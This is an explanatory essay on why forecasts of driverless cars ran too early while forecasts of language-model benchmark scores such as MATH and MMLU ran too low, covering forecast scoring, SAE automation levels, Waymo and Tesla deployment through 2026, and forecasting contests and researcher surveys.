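# Why self-driving forecasts ran too optimistic and language-model forecasts too pessimistic

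## What does it mean for a forecast about AI to be too optimistic or too pessimistic?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence predict what AI systems will be able to do by some date, how dependably they will do it, or how many people will use them. Carmakers, technology firms, government agencies, academic researchers and paid professional forecasters have all published them, and those from 2010 to 2024 erred in opposite directions on driverless cars and language systems. The dates given for driverless cars were too early. In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues reviewed predictions for the United States published up to September 2022 and found that none of the dates companies, government bodies or researchers had given for mass deployment had come true. Forecasts about systems that work with language underestimated progress.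 In August 2021 professional forecasters expected the best AI system to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by the following June, but it scored 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who organised the forecasting contest.

A forecast about AI is too optimistic if it dates an event too early or predicts a higher score than systems reach by the stated date, and too pessimistic if it makes the opposite error. Neither word implies that the technology is good or bad. A taxi driver who dreads robotaxis but expects them everywhere next year is making an optimistic forecast. Steinhardt's forecasters had been too pessimistic about mathematics, and he responded to the surprise by hoping for more work on AI safety, so that it could keep pace.

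### Capability, reliability and deployment

A technology can be ahead of one forecast and behind another because forecasts can be about different things. A forecast may be about capability (doing a task at all), reliability (doing it with a low enough failure rate), or deployment (being in wide public use). Agrawal and colleagues found a similar division in their material, where some predictions were about what the technology could do, some about when people could buy it, and some about its future market share.

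A self-driving car's capability is whether it can cross San Francisco once with nobody touching the wheel, and its reliability is whether it can do so thousands of times a day in whatever conditions arise. A power cut on 20 December 2025 showed the difference. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes how cars from Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops and got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car first sent a request for a human to confirm the move. The requests piled up faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A blackout of that size belongs to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. Deployment is measured by how many cars are in use. Brooks quotes estimates from August 2025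 that add up to about 1,800 Waymo cars in five cities, in a country with roughly 260 million cars.

For a language system, capability is whether it can solve a given competition problem. Reliability is whether it solves the problem again on the next attempt, or with the question reworded, and how much harm it does when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures separates consistency from accuracy. They run each task many times, take the share *p* of successes, and compute (2*p* − 1)². A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, and a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Deployment is a count, such as how many people use a chatbot in a given week or how many firms have put one to work.

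### What counts as a self-driving car

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 car still needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car does not, because it can bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong, but it works only within set limits. A Level 5 car can drive wherever, and in whatever conditions, a typically skilled person could. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out the scale, allows even a Level 5 car to wait out a flood or a white-out snowstorm.

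Those limits are called the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and hours in which a driving system is designed to work. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" means little unless it names the roads, because airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. The manufacturer assigns the level as a statement of design intent, not a measure of how well the car drives, and SAE International notes that no complete set of tests could verify the level.

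The public has used "self-driving" more loosely than this, and its meaning has changed. Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" once meant a car that a family would own and tell where to go, with no driver on board and nobody steering it remotely. It now usually means a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, as Uber or Lyft drivers do, within a mapped area chosen by its operator. SAE International has dropped "self-driving" from its vocabulary because people use it for cars with no driver present, for cars in which nobody is doing the driving, and for cars that automate any part of the driving.

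The meaning of "self-driving" changed for a fairly clear reason. In Brooks's account, the companies that survived kept the name but redefined what they were doing as something more achievable, with a plausible business behind it. A fleet operator can keep its cars on streets it knows and out of bad weather, and it can pay for help. Waymo has a remote operations centre and pays gig workers around $20 to shut a door that a passenger left open. A private owner who wants to drive to a cabin in the snow has none of these advantages. So a forecaster who in 2015 promised a self-driving car for every household, and one who promised taxis in parts of Phoenix, made very different predictions in the same words.

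Remote staff also complicate the definition of "driverless". SAE International separates remote driving, where a distant person steers or brakes, from remote assistance, where that person only gives advice. For example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. A car that takes such advice can still be Level 4. Brooks disagrees, and thinks services that rely on remote humans deliver somewhat less than Level 4 promises. In 2018 he forecast that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By the start of 2025 he granted that Waymo had something in San Francisco that looked and felt like one, but he didn't count it because humans were in the loop. If "driverless" has its usual sense, that nobody sits in the driver's seat though remote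 staff may advise, then his forecast was too pessimistic by about eight years. His objection is stronger as a point about cost, since every remote worker reduces the saving from having no driver.

### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its behaviour depends on adjustable weights, hundreds of billions of them in large models. During training, the network reads an enormous amount of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the computer adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. To answer a question, the trained model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Brooks infers that this produces something that sounds like an answer, which is different from an accurate answer. That inference was natural and probably made low forecasts feel safe, but it is hard to predict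 the next line of a worked solution well without learning something about how the solution works.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a score, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Two that recur in the forecasting record are MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high school to postgraduate level. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer measures progress. A benchmark score is mostly evidence of capability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy does not distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, a difference that matters greatly to anyone relying on the system.

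### How to score a forecast

Before anyone can score a forecast, they have to agree on what would make it true. Judging the outcome by criteria fixed in advance is called resolution, and the details can be finicky. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* sets the deadline for a typical question at one second before midnight, Pacific time. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, another public forecasting site, call for a question's title to match the conditions that will settle it.

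A dispute over the MATH benchmark shows how gaps in the criteria can make it unclear whether a forecast was too optimistic or too pessimistic. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt gave the best score as of June 2023 as 69.6%. A reader then pointed to a newer result of 84.3%, from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and said nothing in the Metaculus question excluded it. Another replied that the MATH problems assumed no calculator, because a solver with one could try a thousand candidate answers and keep whichever fit. A forecast of 77% for that summer would have been too optimistic if running code was excluded and too pessimistic if it was allowed.

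A careful forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of possible outcomes instead of giving a single number. She might start from trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past trend, or from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate. Her credible interval is the range in which she expects the outcome to fall with a stated probability, such as 90%. A result should fall outside a 90% interval one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't mean the forecast was bad. But when result after result lands above the upper end, the forecasts are too pessimistic, and bad luck is not an adequate explanation.

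Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 80% likely should occur. Steinhardt observes that most novices make their 95% intervals too narrow. Practice improves calibration, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, have usually practiced a lot.

The usual yardstick for probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between the stated probability and the truth for each possible outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not), squaring the gaps and adding them up. The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible. For a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance:

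- if it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18;
- if it does not, the score is (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)² = 0.98.

Some authors keep only one of the two terms, which halves every figure. Brier's own example was ten rain forecasts that averaged 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who knew only that frequency and said 30% every time would have averaged 0.42.

Squaring the error removes an incentive to exaggerate. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule that awards points equal to the probability given to the correct outcome. Under that rule, a person who believes an outcome is 70% likely can expect 0.58 points for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty. Under Brier's rule, where lower is better, the same person can expect 0.42 for honesty and 0.60 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if nobody can expect to gain by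 stating a probability they do not believe.

Much of the driving record is hard to score this way because it consists of announced targets. A chief executive who names a year for driverless cars is stating what the company intends, usually without a probability, so the scorer has to supply one. If the date is treated as certain, a miss gets the worst possible score, 2. Treating it as an even bet seems fairer and scores 0.5 whatever happens, but then about half of the dates should hold. Brooks counts eighteen executive predictions that came due by the end of 2025, and none came true, though they amount to far fewer than eighteen independent tests because they all depended on much the same technology. Steinhardt's forecasters competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question, under a payment rule that rewarded accuracy, whereas executives also use dates to recruit engineers and reassure investors,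 and may announce one while privately thinking it will slip. A missed target is therefore good evidence that a plan failed but much weaker evidence of what the people behind it believed.

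## What was predicted about self-driving cars, and what happened?

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving in traffic as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They argued that a left turn across oncoming cars involves so many factors that they could hardly imagine anyone finding "the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behaviour". Frey and Osborne (2017) quote the passage in *The Future of Employment* to show how fast the technology then advanced, since six years later Google was testing self-driving cars in Californian traffic.

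Google announced its self-driving car project in October 2010, when its cars had covered 140,000 miles, according to AP's *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010). Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, said a backup driver always sat behind the wheel to monitor the software. Templeton wrote in *Google robocar breakthrough* (2010) that Google had got this far sooner than he and many others had predicted, and that its cars had driven stretches of up to 1,000 miles in which the person overseeing the car felt no need to step in.

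The earliest modern forecasts about self-driving cars were too pessimistic. Google's tests showed that the cars could do what doubters had said they couldn't. The tests were much weaker evidence of reliability, because the cars kept to particular routes and a person was there to correct the software's mistakes. Within two years, people at Google were nevertheless giving dates for when the public would be able to use self-driving cars.

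### What the published forecasts add up to

People were predicting driverless cars long before Google's project began. At a 1939 exhibit, General Motors showed visitors a future of self-driving cars on highways. The technology researcher Jameson Wetmore has remarked that at every point in the past fifty years, somebody was saying such cars were twenty years away. Agrawal and colleagues, who quote Wetmore, made the most systematic attempt to collect the forecasts.

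They searched three databases of peer-reviewed work from 1990 to September 2022, plus a fourth that holds transport research reports, and got 2,421 results. They read 633 articles in full and found a date for automated passenger cars in 100 of them. Most of those 100 had taken the date from another source, so they followed the citations back to the originals and ended with 67 timelines from 43 sources. Much of the consensus people remember from the 2010s was the same few dates being repeated.

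Six of the 67 timelines, published between 1967 and 1997, concern automated highways, an American scheme for steering cars in tight formation with help from the road. The other 61 concern cars that drive themselves, and nearly all were made after 2010. The median forecast was that such cars would reach the market six years after the date of writing. Seven forecasters also gave a later, more cautious date, with a median of ten years. The median forecast was five years for Level 4 cars and thirteen for Level 5.

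Forecasters expected Level 4 cars to be on the market in five years but Level 4 technology to be ready in 6.5, although the technology has to come first. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the cautious sources gave a date for the technology but declined to give one for sales, which would mean that the published sales dates came disproportionately from optimists. The 6.5-year figure rests on only two forecasts, though, so the reversed order may be due to chance.

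In company statements collected from newspapers and press releases, the median predicted wait was 4.5 years for private cars (20 statements), 3.5 years for taxis and delivery (10) and 1.5 years for the technology alone (6). The paper suggests that companies predicted shorter waits than researchers because companies had money at stake, and because outsiders lacked current data and relied on the history of products like digital cameras and smartphones.

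In 2016 the median researcher expected driverless cars to be on the market in 2022, and the median carmaker expected them around the end of 2020. In 2022 the leading American service was a few dozen cars working at night. Researchers, unlike carmakers, had no shares to sell, but their typical forecast was better by a couple of years at most, which is small compared with the error.

The review has limits, most of which it states. There were too many company statements to search exhaustively, so the team aimed for a roughly representative sample from the major firms. Newspapers probably over-report bold dates, which would make the industry's forecasts look worse than they were. The review covers only American and worldwide forecasts, and where a source named no automation level, the team inferred one from context. The main finding, that nobody had met a date for mass deployment, is as of September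 2022, when several of the dates were still in the future.

Forecasts of market share look worse. In most of those the review covers, automated vehicles make up 10–25% of all vehicles by 2030 and more than half by 2050. Ten percent of American cars would be about 26 million.

### Ten dated statements

Most of the statements below come from Agrawal and colleagues. The Lyft forecast and the outcome of Honda's come from a 2021 retrospective on the technology site Gizmodo, and Tesla's forecast of a million robotaxis comes from Brooks (2023), an earlier edition of his annual scorecard.

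| Made | Who | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google | Self-driving cars commercially available | Before 2017 | Missed. Its offshoot Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020 |
| 2014 | Chris Urmson, Google | Self-driving so common that his son would never need a licence | 2019 | Missed |
| 2015 | Mark Fields, Ford | Self-driving cars available in set areas, not necessarily from Ford | 2020 | Arguably met by Waymo in Phoenix |
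| 2016 | BMW | Level 3 to 5 cars in production | 2021 | Missed. In 2021 BMW promised Level 3 for 2022 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed. Lyft sold its self-driving division that year |
| 2016 | Tesla | A Tesla drives coast to coast with no driver | 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | Tesla | Driverless Teslas commercially available | 2018 | Missed. In 2017 Tesla said 2019 |
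| 2017 | Cruise, owned by General Motors | Commercial launch at scale in cities | 2019 | Missed. Paid driverless rides began in 2022 with about 32 cars |
| 2017 | Honda | Level 3 cars in mass production | 2020 | First car in March 2021 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | One million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed. The number was still zero at the end of 2022 |

Agrawal and colleagues mark the Ford and Honda forecasts as unmet, which seems harsh. Honda's Level 3 car, the Legend, reached the market about three months late. Ford's Fields had predicted only that some company would have cars working in defined areas, and Waymo was offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix by October 2020. Brooks, however, thought the Phoenix service was too small to count, and wrote at the start of 2022 that driverless taxis had not arrived in any meaningful way even there.

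Both forecasts were narrow, and neither was for driverless cars for everybody. McKinsey's 2017 forecast did well for the same reason. The consultancy expected Level 4 vehicles within about five years, but only for particular uses and places, and warned that proving them safe could take years more because they would have to handle so many uncommon situations. Gizmodo called this remarkably prescient. The forecasts that failed worst were for large-scale use, such as self-driving cars providing most of Lyft's rides, a million robotaxis, or the ten million self-driving cars that Business Insider in 2016 expected by 2020.

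Tesla repeatedly predicted that self-driving was two years away or less. In 2016 the company said driverless cars were one or two years away, and in 2017 it said two. In 2019 it promised a "feature-complete" system by the end of that year, and in 2021 it again set a year-end date, this time for Level 5. If Tesla had learned from each miss, it would have predicted longer waits, but its predicted waits got shorter, if anything.

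Urmson did change his forecast. In 2019, when he was running the self-driving company Aurora, he again looked five years ahead but predicted a limited number of self-driving cars on the road by 2024. Agrawal and colleagues give the number as potentially thousands, while the headline of the Forbes article they cite has hundreds. Waymo alone reported 1,500 cars in May 2025, so hundreds was right and thousands was slightly high.

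### The dates that fell due after 2022

The review includes eight company forecasts, Urmson's among them, whose target dates fell between the end of the review and the end of 2025. Four were clearly wrong. Intel expected driverless cars to be commercially available by 2022, and Nissan expected them by 2025. Both meant cars that people could buy, and neither forecast came true. Renault-Nissan and Microsoft expected driverless taxis by 2025. Motional, a developer working with Lyft, planned a robotaxi service in major American cities for 2023. By Brooks's count, only Cruise, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox had put taxis with no operator on board into service in the United States by the end of 2025.

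Honda probably also missed its 2025 date for "production-ready" Level 4 cars, though only Honda could say what the phrase meant. The developer Pony.ai's 2023 date was a different kind of promise, about how it would build its own fleet.

That leaves Urmson's forecast and one from Continental, a parts supplier, which said in 2016 that automated vehicles would be available on controlled-access highways by 2025. Waymo began taking passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Continental gets only partial credit, because its forecast was about private cars rather than taxis. That makes two of the eight forecasts roughly right, compared with none of the eighteen executive predictions in Brooks's tally. Part of the difference is whether a forecaster gets credit when a rival delivers. Withholding that credit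 is better for judging a company's plans, but it ignores evidence that the forecaster was right about the technology.

By 2022 the industry had grown pessimistic. Ford had planned to have Level 4 taxis in production by 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo after spending $3.6 billion. Bloomberg complained that the industry had spent $100 billion and was going nowhere. That same year, Zoox estimated that the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away. The next-longest estimate in the industry sample was 15 years.

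About three years later, Zoox was carrying passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles with no steering wheel. The rides were free and, as Brooks describes it, open only to people who had applied. If the 2022 statement was about driverless service of any kind, it was too pessimistic by at least about seventeen years, one of the largest errors in the record. It could still prove right if it was about mass deployment. Either way, the industry seems to have predicted mostly short waits while money was coming in and a very long one when projects were closing.

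### What arrived, and when

In 2015, Google gave its first ride with nobody at the wheel, in Austin. The next year it turned the project into a separate company, Waymo. In 2019 Waymo began running some taxis without a driver in Chandler, near Phoenix. It opened the driverless service to the general public in October 2020, ten years after Google announced its first tests.

San Francisco was next, and Cruise was the first to offer driverless rides there. Brooks took three on one evening in May 2022. The service ran from about 10:30 at night to 5 in the morning, in good weather and away from the congested parts of the city. One car went ten blocks out of its way, probably to avoid traffic, and the rides took about twice as long as they would have with a human driver. The cars also avoided unprotected left turns, those made across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, which Levy and Murnane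 had chosen as their hard case eighteen years earlier. The cars preferred to make three right turns around the block.

Brooks thought Cruise's service was more impressive than any other company's, but he reported that it was losing $5 million a day and judged it decades away from making a profit. Cruise began charging for rides later in 2022 and expanded to other cities. In 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the person for tens of feet. Cruise was not fully open about the incident. General Motors suspended the service late that year and disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

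Waymo meanwhile grew from a small base. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, as the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026), and more than 500,000 a week in 2026. At the end of 2025 it served five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Brooks noted that Waymo had promised five more for 2026 and thought it had a good chance of opening them, and it opened nine.

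Outlets disagree about how many metropolitan areas Waymo serves. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, counted 13 on 1 September, when Waymo launched in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 a day later, and 中财网 counted 15 in December. The five areas from 2025 plus Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Tampa make 14.

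A launch can also have more than one date. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company admitted Dallas riders from a waiting list in February and everyone else in August, after nearly 150,000 people had used the service. A question asking whether Waymo would "launch in Dallas by June" could resolve either way, depending on which date counted. A later Waymo notice gives 14 October as the date San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone.

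### The position in December 2026

Waymo suspended freeway trips in November and gives its half a million rides a week on city streets, and its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, as Sataua reports. The weekly ride figure is credible because regulators' data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The same data show that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles, which is a reason to be careful about treating ride growth as commercial success.

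Waymo's service area is also growing quickly. In late October the company added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is nearly the size of its entire territory between San Francisco and San Jose a year earlier.

Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but Herger cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and smaller numbers elsewhere. The total is at least 3,600, about twice the estimate for August 2025. Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020. For driverless cars to make up 10% of American vehicles by 2030, the low end of most published forecasts, a fleet of Waymo's present size would have to grow about 7,000-fold in four years. The 2030 deadline has not passed, but the chance that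 those forecasts will come true is negligible.

Brooks's own forecast that no such service would cover 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028 will probably hold, since Waymo would have to more than triple its cities in one year. His forecasts about Tesla have held up less well. At the start of 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to becoming a real service. Tesla then had a small fleet in Austin, paying customers rode with a safety monitor, and Musk had just missed a target of six more cities by the end of 2025. Brooks also thought the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel, was years away from any realistic deployment.

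By December 2026 Tesla was running robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida and had driven 10 million driverless miles, according to company figures in *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), from the Chinese site 新浪汽车. Cybercabs were already in service around Austin and Dallas. The operation is still limited, with less than a twentieth of Waymo's driverless mileage, but within twelve months it had shown that a careful sceptic with fifty years in the field was too pessimistic.

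Musk made his newest forecast at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he was "99% confident" that the company's cars would drive themselves without supervision everywhere on Earth in 2027. Executives rarely attach a probability to a date, and this one makes the forecast easy to score. Under Brier's rule, he will score 0.0002 if he is right and 1.96 if he is wrong, close to the worst possible score of 2. Tesla's earlier dates for driverless cars give little reason to expect him to be right.

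It is less clear what would make Musk's 2027 forecast correct. The article *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (trend, 2026) reports that, according to Musk, the date people can use the system depends on regulators. The forecast is therefore about what the software can do, and where Tesla operates at the end of 2027 could not settle it. Software that literally works everywhere would be Level 5, which no company claims to have and which John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 would never exist.

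Minutes later a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, and Musk became more cautious. He said Tesla would sell a few in December and more in 2027. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) records the practical difficulty he described: when a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla's staff move it remotely, and the software that would let an owner do so is not finished.

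## What was predicted about language and reasoning systems, and what happened?

The best-documented forecasts about language systems come from contests and surveys rather than company announcements, and most have probabilities attached.

Steinhardt's contest of August 2021 ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 on MATH, MMLU and two computer vision tests. They gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check how sure they had been as well as what they expected. The pay was modest, at about $80 per person for each benchmark, because each benchmark had only $5,000 for all four years.

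### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

The MATH and MMLU benchmarks both looked hard when they were released. When MATH came out in early 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of its problems. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger, and concluded that substantial progress would take better algorithms, not just more scale. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, but they had only an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand, so those figures probably make the problems look harder than they are. On MMLU, guessing would earn about 25%. When the benchmark appeared in 2020, most models scored only slightly higher than that, but OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44%.

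For June 2022, the forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. They expected MATH scores to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast startlingly high. He wrote in 2021 that his own range might not have reached 50%, and he believed most researchers expected less progress than he did. One person told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

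By the deadline, the best scores were 67.5% on MMLU and 50.3% on MATH, both outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. In less than a year, MATH scores had risen almost to the level the forecasters expected after four years. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, and the journalist Kelsey Piper noted in *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, that the forecasters had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The forecast for video recognition was slightly low (73.0% against an actual 75.3%), and only the forecast for image classifiers' accuracy on deliberately altered pictures was too high.

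The MMLU forecast was out of date within four months. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* lists a score of 60.0% in December 2021 for Gopher, a model from Google's DeepMind laboratory. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, set the 67.5% record the following March.

MATH scores rose in a single jump, from a best published score of about 7% to the 50.3% achieved by Minerva, a Google model. The Minerva paper also mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. Steinhardt reports that Google released Minerva's result on the day the question resolved, while Cotra and Piper date the paper to 29 June, one day earlier. Had Google waited another week, the question would probably have resolved at about 7%, making the forecast of 12.7% slightly too optimistic. The forecasters would still have proved too pessimistic about 2023, because Minerva would have beaten their 21% forecast for that year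 almost a year before it fell due. When progress comes in jumps, we can learn little from the size of a miss on a single date.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Perhaps $80 wasn't enough to make them try, or perhaps people used to forecasting geopolitics lacked the right skills. Hypermind's software also capped how wide a distribution could be, which would push forecasters towards overconfidence. Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong forecasting record, later called his own MATH forecast quite poor. He thought that even if he could have given his distribution any shape, he would very likely have put less than a 5% chance on a score as high as 50.3%.

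Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters he chose for their record and their interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They had no cap on their distributions. Minerva, Google's 2022 model, scored at about their 75th percentile, so they saw roughly a one in four chance that the best system in 2026 would do better. These careful, well-paid forecasters made much the same mistake, which is good evidence that low pay and clumsy software don't explain the miss.

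### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, after an hour's discussion with his research group. Scores on the MATH benchmark had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and would reach 85% if that rate continued. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big first jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. He also got 71% from a separate list of improvements that engineers could plausibly make to Minerva. He then raised his median to 73%, because his earlier forecasts had been too low and the Metaculus crowd was at 74%.

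| Benchmark and deadline | Hypermind | Steinhardt | Metaculus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | – | – | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | – | – | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 73% | 74% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 82% | close to Steinhardt's | 86.4% |

Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read his published reasoning. They did well on MATH, with a narrower range that still contained the result, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

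The MMLU miss is hard to excuse. Chinchilla had the best overall score, but Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics questions. In July 2022, Steinhardt calculated that combining their strengths, using existing methods, would give a score of 74.2%, which was higher than Hypermind's forecast for a year later. One participant suspected that seeing the current score on Hypermind led uninformed forecasters to guess lower. The same participant had sat out the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. People in the industry already knew some of the results that outside forecasters were trying to predict.

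Steinhardt acknowledges that two good forecasts can't establish that anyone is well calibrated. Metaculus was also less accurate further ahead. In July 2022 its median forecast for MATH in 2025 was 88%, and by 2025 the best systems scored above 97% on a widely used selection of 500 MATH problems. The forecast was about nine points too low, compared with about 45 points for the 2021 forecast of 52%. Metaculus was slower to adjust on mathematical contests. After Minerva, its forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading contest for school students, moved from about ten years away to about seven. AI systems reached gold-medal level three years later.

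### The persuasion tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two groups explained their forecasts to each other over four months, with rewards for persuasive arguments. Neither group persuaded the other much. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

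Four of those outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long texts. The fourth was gold-level performance at the Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
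|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts for the three benchmarks are not alarming, because events with a 20–40% chance happen often and the four outcomes, like the car executives' dates, are far from independent. The superforecasters' average, below 10%, is harder to attribute to chance. Both groups forecast the Olympiad result badly. Under Brier's rule, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored 1.91 and the experts 1.67, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.5.

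The superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both were too optimistic about climate technology, so the superforecasters' weakness seems to have been specific to AI. Part of the reason was that they missed the news about Minerva. In the tournament's opening stage, they thought there was only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, when Minerva was about to reach 50% or had just done so. They raised their forecasts later. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have started out higher because they had heard about Minerva in time, which would be an advantage of expertise but would not require a better theory of how AI develops.

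### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, and again in the summer of 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. She used the same wording both times. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander graded both groups' answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

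The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 did well overall. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one result fell outside their 90% intervals. They expected AI to write a passable history essay in 2023, which is when Alexander's judges thought it did. But Cotra and Piper found that progress was slower than the researchers expected in robotics and game-playing, and faster in language and programming. The researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and it still had not two years later. They expected it to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, and it did so in 2021.

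The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. AI had passed nine of the milestones by the time Alexander wrote, all earlier than the researchers' median dates. It had passed three of them before the survey began, including winning at poker, which it did in 2019 and the researchers expected in 2027. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it passed five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

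Alexander's count of nine milestones early and none late is limited evidence that the researchers were too pessimistic, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and nothing could have been late by 2023. The survey's intervals are better evidence. By Alexander's reading, eight of the nine milestones came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. If all 32 milestones in the survey had a 10% chance of arriving that soon, about three should have done so.

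He suspects that the researchers were giving a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than forecasting a date. People may say "five to ten years" about a task that sounds moderately hard, whenever they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the median date moved three years later, so the researchers seem to have been about halfway between forecasting a fixed date and repeating the same number of years. If so, the 2016 answers were accurate partly by luck. Tesla's forecasts had a similar flaw, but the number of years it kept repeating was too small.

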